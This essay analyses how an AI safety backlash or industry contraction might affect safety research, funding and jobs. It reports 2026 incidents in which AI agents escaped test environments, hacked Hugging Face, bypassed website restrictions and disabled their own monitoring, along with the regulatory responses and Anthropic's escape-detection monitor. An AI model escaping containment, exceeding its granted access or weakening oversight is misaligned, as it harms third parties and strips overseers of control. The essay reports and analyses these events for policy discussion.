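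A backlash would give researchers this kind of time only if it slowed AI development more than it slowed safety research. Suppose each generation of models raises 12 new safety problems, a new generation arrives every year, and researchers solve eight problems a year. They fall four problems behind with each generation. If a law stretches the gap between generations to 18 months, they solve 12 problems in that time and keep up. But if the gap grows to 18 months because investors have left, and half the safety researchers have lost their jobs too, the rest solve only six problems in that time and fall six behind with each generation instead of four.

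### Would the work move abroad or become secret?

A national slowdown could also push AI development to other countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, describes the worries that China would catch up if only America paused, and that the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to obey. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely.

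In 2022 lc doubted that moving would work, because researchers who left would lose their funding and the advantages of being near other experts. That argument was more persuasive when American companies were further ahead. Chinese open-weight models now trail by only about half a year on cyber tasks, so if only the United States delayed development by a year, it could lose its whole lead on those tasks. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, but he accepts that checking compliance would be difficult. American safety researchers could still study published Chinese models, but they would have much less influence over how developers trained them.

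Secrecy is a more direct threat to safety expertise. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), Matthew Petti of Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses. This concern is reasonable for a ban that covered independent researchers, but it applies less to rules for a few frontier companies, which already keep their most capable models to themselves.

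Even without a ban, a company may say less after an accident because anything it publishes can help someone sue it. Confidential reports like INPO's can avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them. A legal duty to report incidents, such as California's, makes silence riskier, but it can't make a company describe an incident in enough detail for other engineers to learn from it.

### Agents outside their tests

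On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after the hacking. OpenAI's oversight therefore failed while the industry was booming.

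Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

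These incidents led to new safety work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests for escapes. It found none in tests run inside its own containment software, but found several faults in how staff had set up that software. Within weeks or months, Anthropic developed the kind of operating expertise that reactor crews gained after Three Mile Island.

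The incidents also led to limits on some tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Evaluators can use copies of websites instead, but a model may behave differently if it can tell that a site is fake. This is the best example from 2026 of an incident making safety research harder. However, Anthropic imposed the limit itself and had good reason to, because its tests had been affecting people who never agreed to take part.

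Companies disclosed more than before, though often late. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

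### What governments and company heads did

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) first reported this in *Scoop*, and the agency confirmed it to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

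The investigation may make companies more careful, but it will also create a lot of work for lawyers. The FTC reportedly planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. If these include non-profit evaluators, a group with a few dozen staff could spend weeks collecting documents instead of doing research. Six days after the subpoenas, OpenAI still disclosed two more cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Any lasting effect on what companies publish would take longer to appear.

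Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission can fine companies, so its investigations could matter more than voluntary promises. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the tests in which the incidents happened because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

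Company heads also asked for a slowdown. Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has something to gain from rules that hold its rivals back, which makes outside enforcement more important but isn't evidence that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

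At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that runs short of money can drop the audits without breaking a legally enforceable promise.

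Anthropic had meanwhile promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and by November some had started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. He also wanted the law to slow development and prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

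### Did anyone lose money or jobs?

There is no sign that investment in AI fell. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Business investment in AI helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026).

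The effect on safety jobs is less clear. Britain announced more money for its AI Security Institute in October, and Amodei promised to "redouble" Anthropic's work on safety. But companies don't publish comparable safety budgets, and there seems to be no full count of the field's staff after September 2025. Hiring could have slowed at some companies without outsiders noticing.

The events of 2026 suggest that incidents can increase demand for safety work while an industry is growing, as happened in chemical engineering. They can't show what companies would do with their safety staff if sales collapsed. Five months is also too short to rule out a later decline, since nuclear research funding was still rising two years after Three Mile Island.

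### The campaign against safety advocates

The sharpest attacks of the autumn were on people who warn about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a series of messages about the company, which drew more than 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how news coverage and calls for regulation increased, and how a campaign against safety advocates began almost immediately. The campaign's supporters called the advocates doomers, tied them to the political left, and accused them of serving OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

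Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, then sorted posts from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. All nine became more common right after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that oppose AI regulation. Others belonged to commentators with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who thought the fears were company hype.

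This is decent evidence that industry figures helped spread the campaign, but weaker evidence that anybody coordinated it, because people with similar interests often react to the same news in the same way. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so the sample can't show how much of the public criticism came from the industry. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are campaigning on the other side too.

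The campaign could harm oversight even if investment does not fall. One of its targets was METR, the non-profit that Amodei had named as an example of an embedded evaluator. If politicians see evaluators as partisans, they may deny them a legal role or public money. The Chemical Safety Board's history shows that overseers can lose a president's support while their industry is doing well, and that they may survive if the companies they investigate defend them.

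So far the campaign's effects seem limited. Polling that Johnston cites suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than over the previous year. The White House signed its accord three weeks after Coxon resigned, while also helping to spread the attacks. Evaluators still started work at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

### A thousand safety jobs

To illustrate what a contraction might do, suppose donors pay for all the non-profit jobs in the September 2025 count and half the university jobs, while governments pay for the rest of the university jobs and their own staff. Of every 1,000 safety staff, companies would then pay for about 170, donors for 630 and governments for 200.

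Suppose AI shares crash, companies cut half of their safety jobs, and donors stop funding 30% of the jobs they support. That leaves 85 company jobs and 441 donor-funded ones. To keep the total at 1,000, governments would have to fund 474 jobs, about 2.4 times as many as before. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, the extra 274 jobs would cost about $96 million a year, more than six times the 2026 budget of the American government's AI testing centre.

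The count probably missed many company employees. If companies paid for 600 of the 1,000 jobs, donors for 250 and governments for 150, the same cuts would leave 475 company and donor jobs. To keep the total at 1,000, governments would then have to pay for 525 jobs, 3.5 times as many as before. This is an extreme case, because it assumes the count missed about 1,200 company staff.

The next table uses invented percentages to show the total number of jobs in three situations. In regulated growth, companies increase jobs by 30%, donors by 20% and governments by 50%. In a contraction with required safety work, the law limits company job cuts to 20%, donors cut 30%, and governments still add 50%. In a contraction without required safety work, companies cut 50%, donors cut 30%, and governments add none.

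| Situation | Mix based on the 2025 count | Mix with 60% in companies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Regulated growth | 1,277 | 1,305 |
| Contraction with required safety work | 877 | 880 |
| Contraction without required safety work | 726 | 625 |

Laws that protect company safety jobs make a large difference if most of the field works in companies. On the 2025 count, they save only 51 jobs out of 1,000, because donors fund most of the field and no law can make them keep giving. In the worst case, donors' cuts eliminate 189 jobs and companies' cuts eliminate 85. Legally required safety work would also favour testers and auditors over people who study problems that no rule yet covers, as it did at the NRC in the 1980s.

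A contraction could also reduce the influence of safety-minded recruits. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice when candidates told them this was the reason. Candidates have this influence only while companies are competing to hire them, so an engineer with one job offer is in no position to complain about the employer's testing.

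Some people who lost their jobs could move into safety work. An engineer who has trained frontier models knows things about them that most outside researchers don't, and the field's biggest shortage is of senior people. Hiring from a company in retreat has worked before in gene therapy, as with Avigen's manufacturing expert. But AI safety already turns away many willing juniors, so more applicants would help only if they included people who could supervise others and somebody could pay them. Donors who wanted to hire them would need to sell some of their AI shares during the boom, because the shares might be worth a fifth as much by the time those engineers were looking for work.
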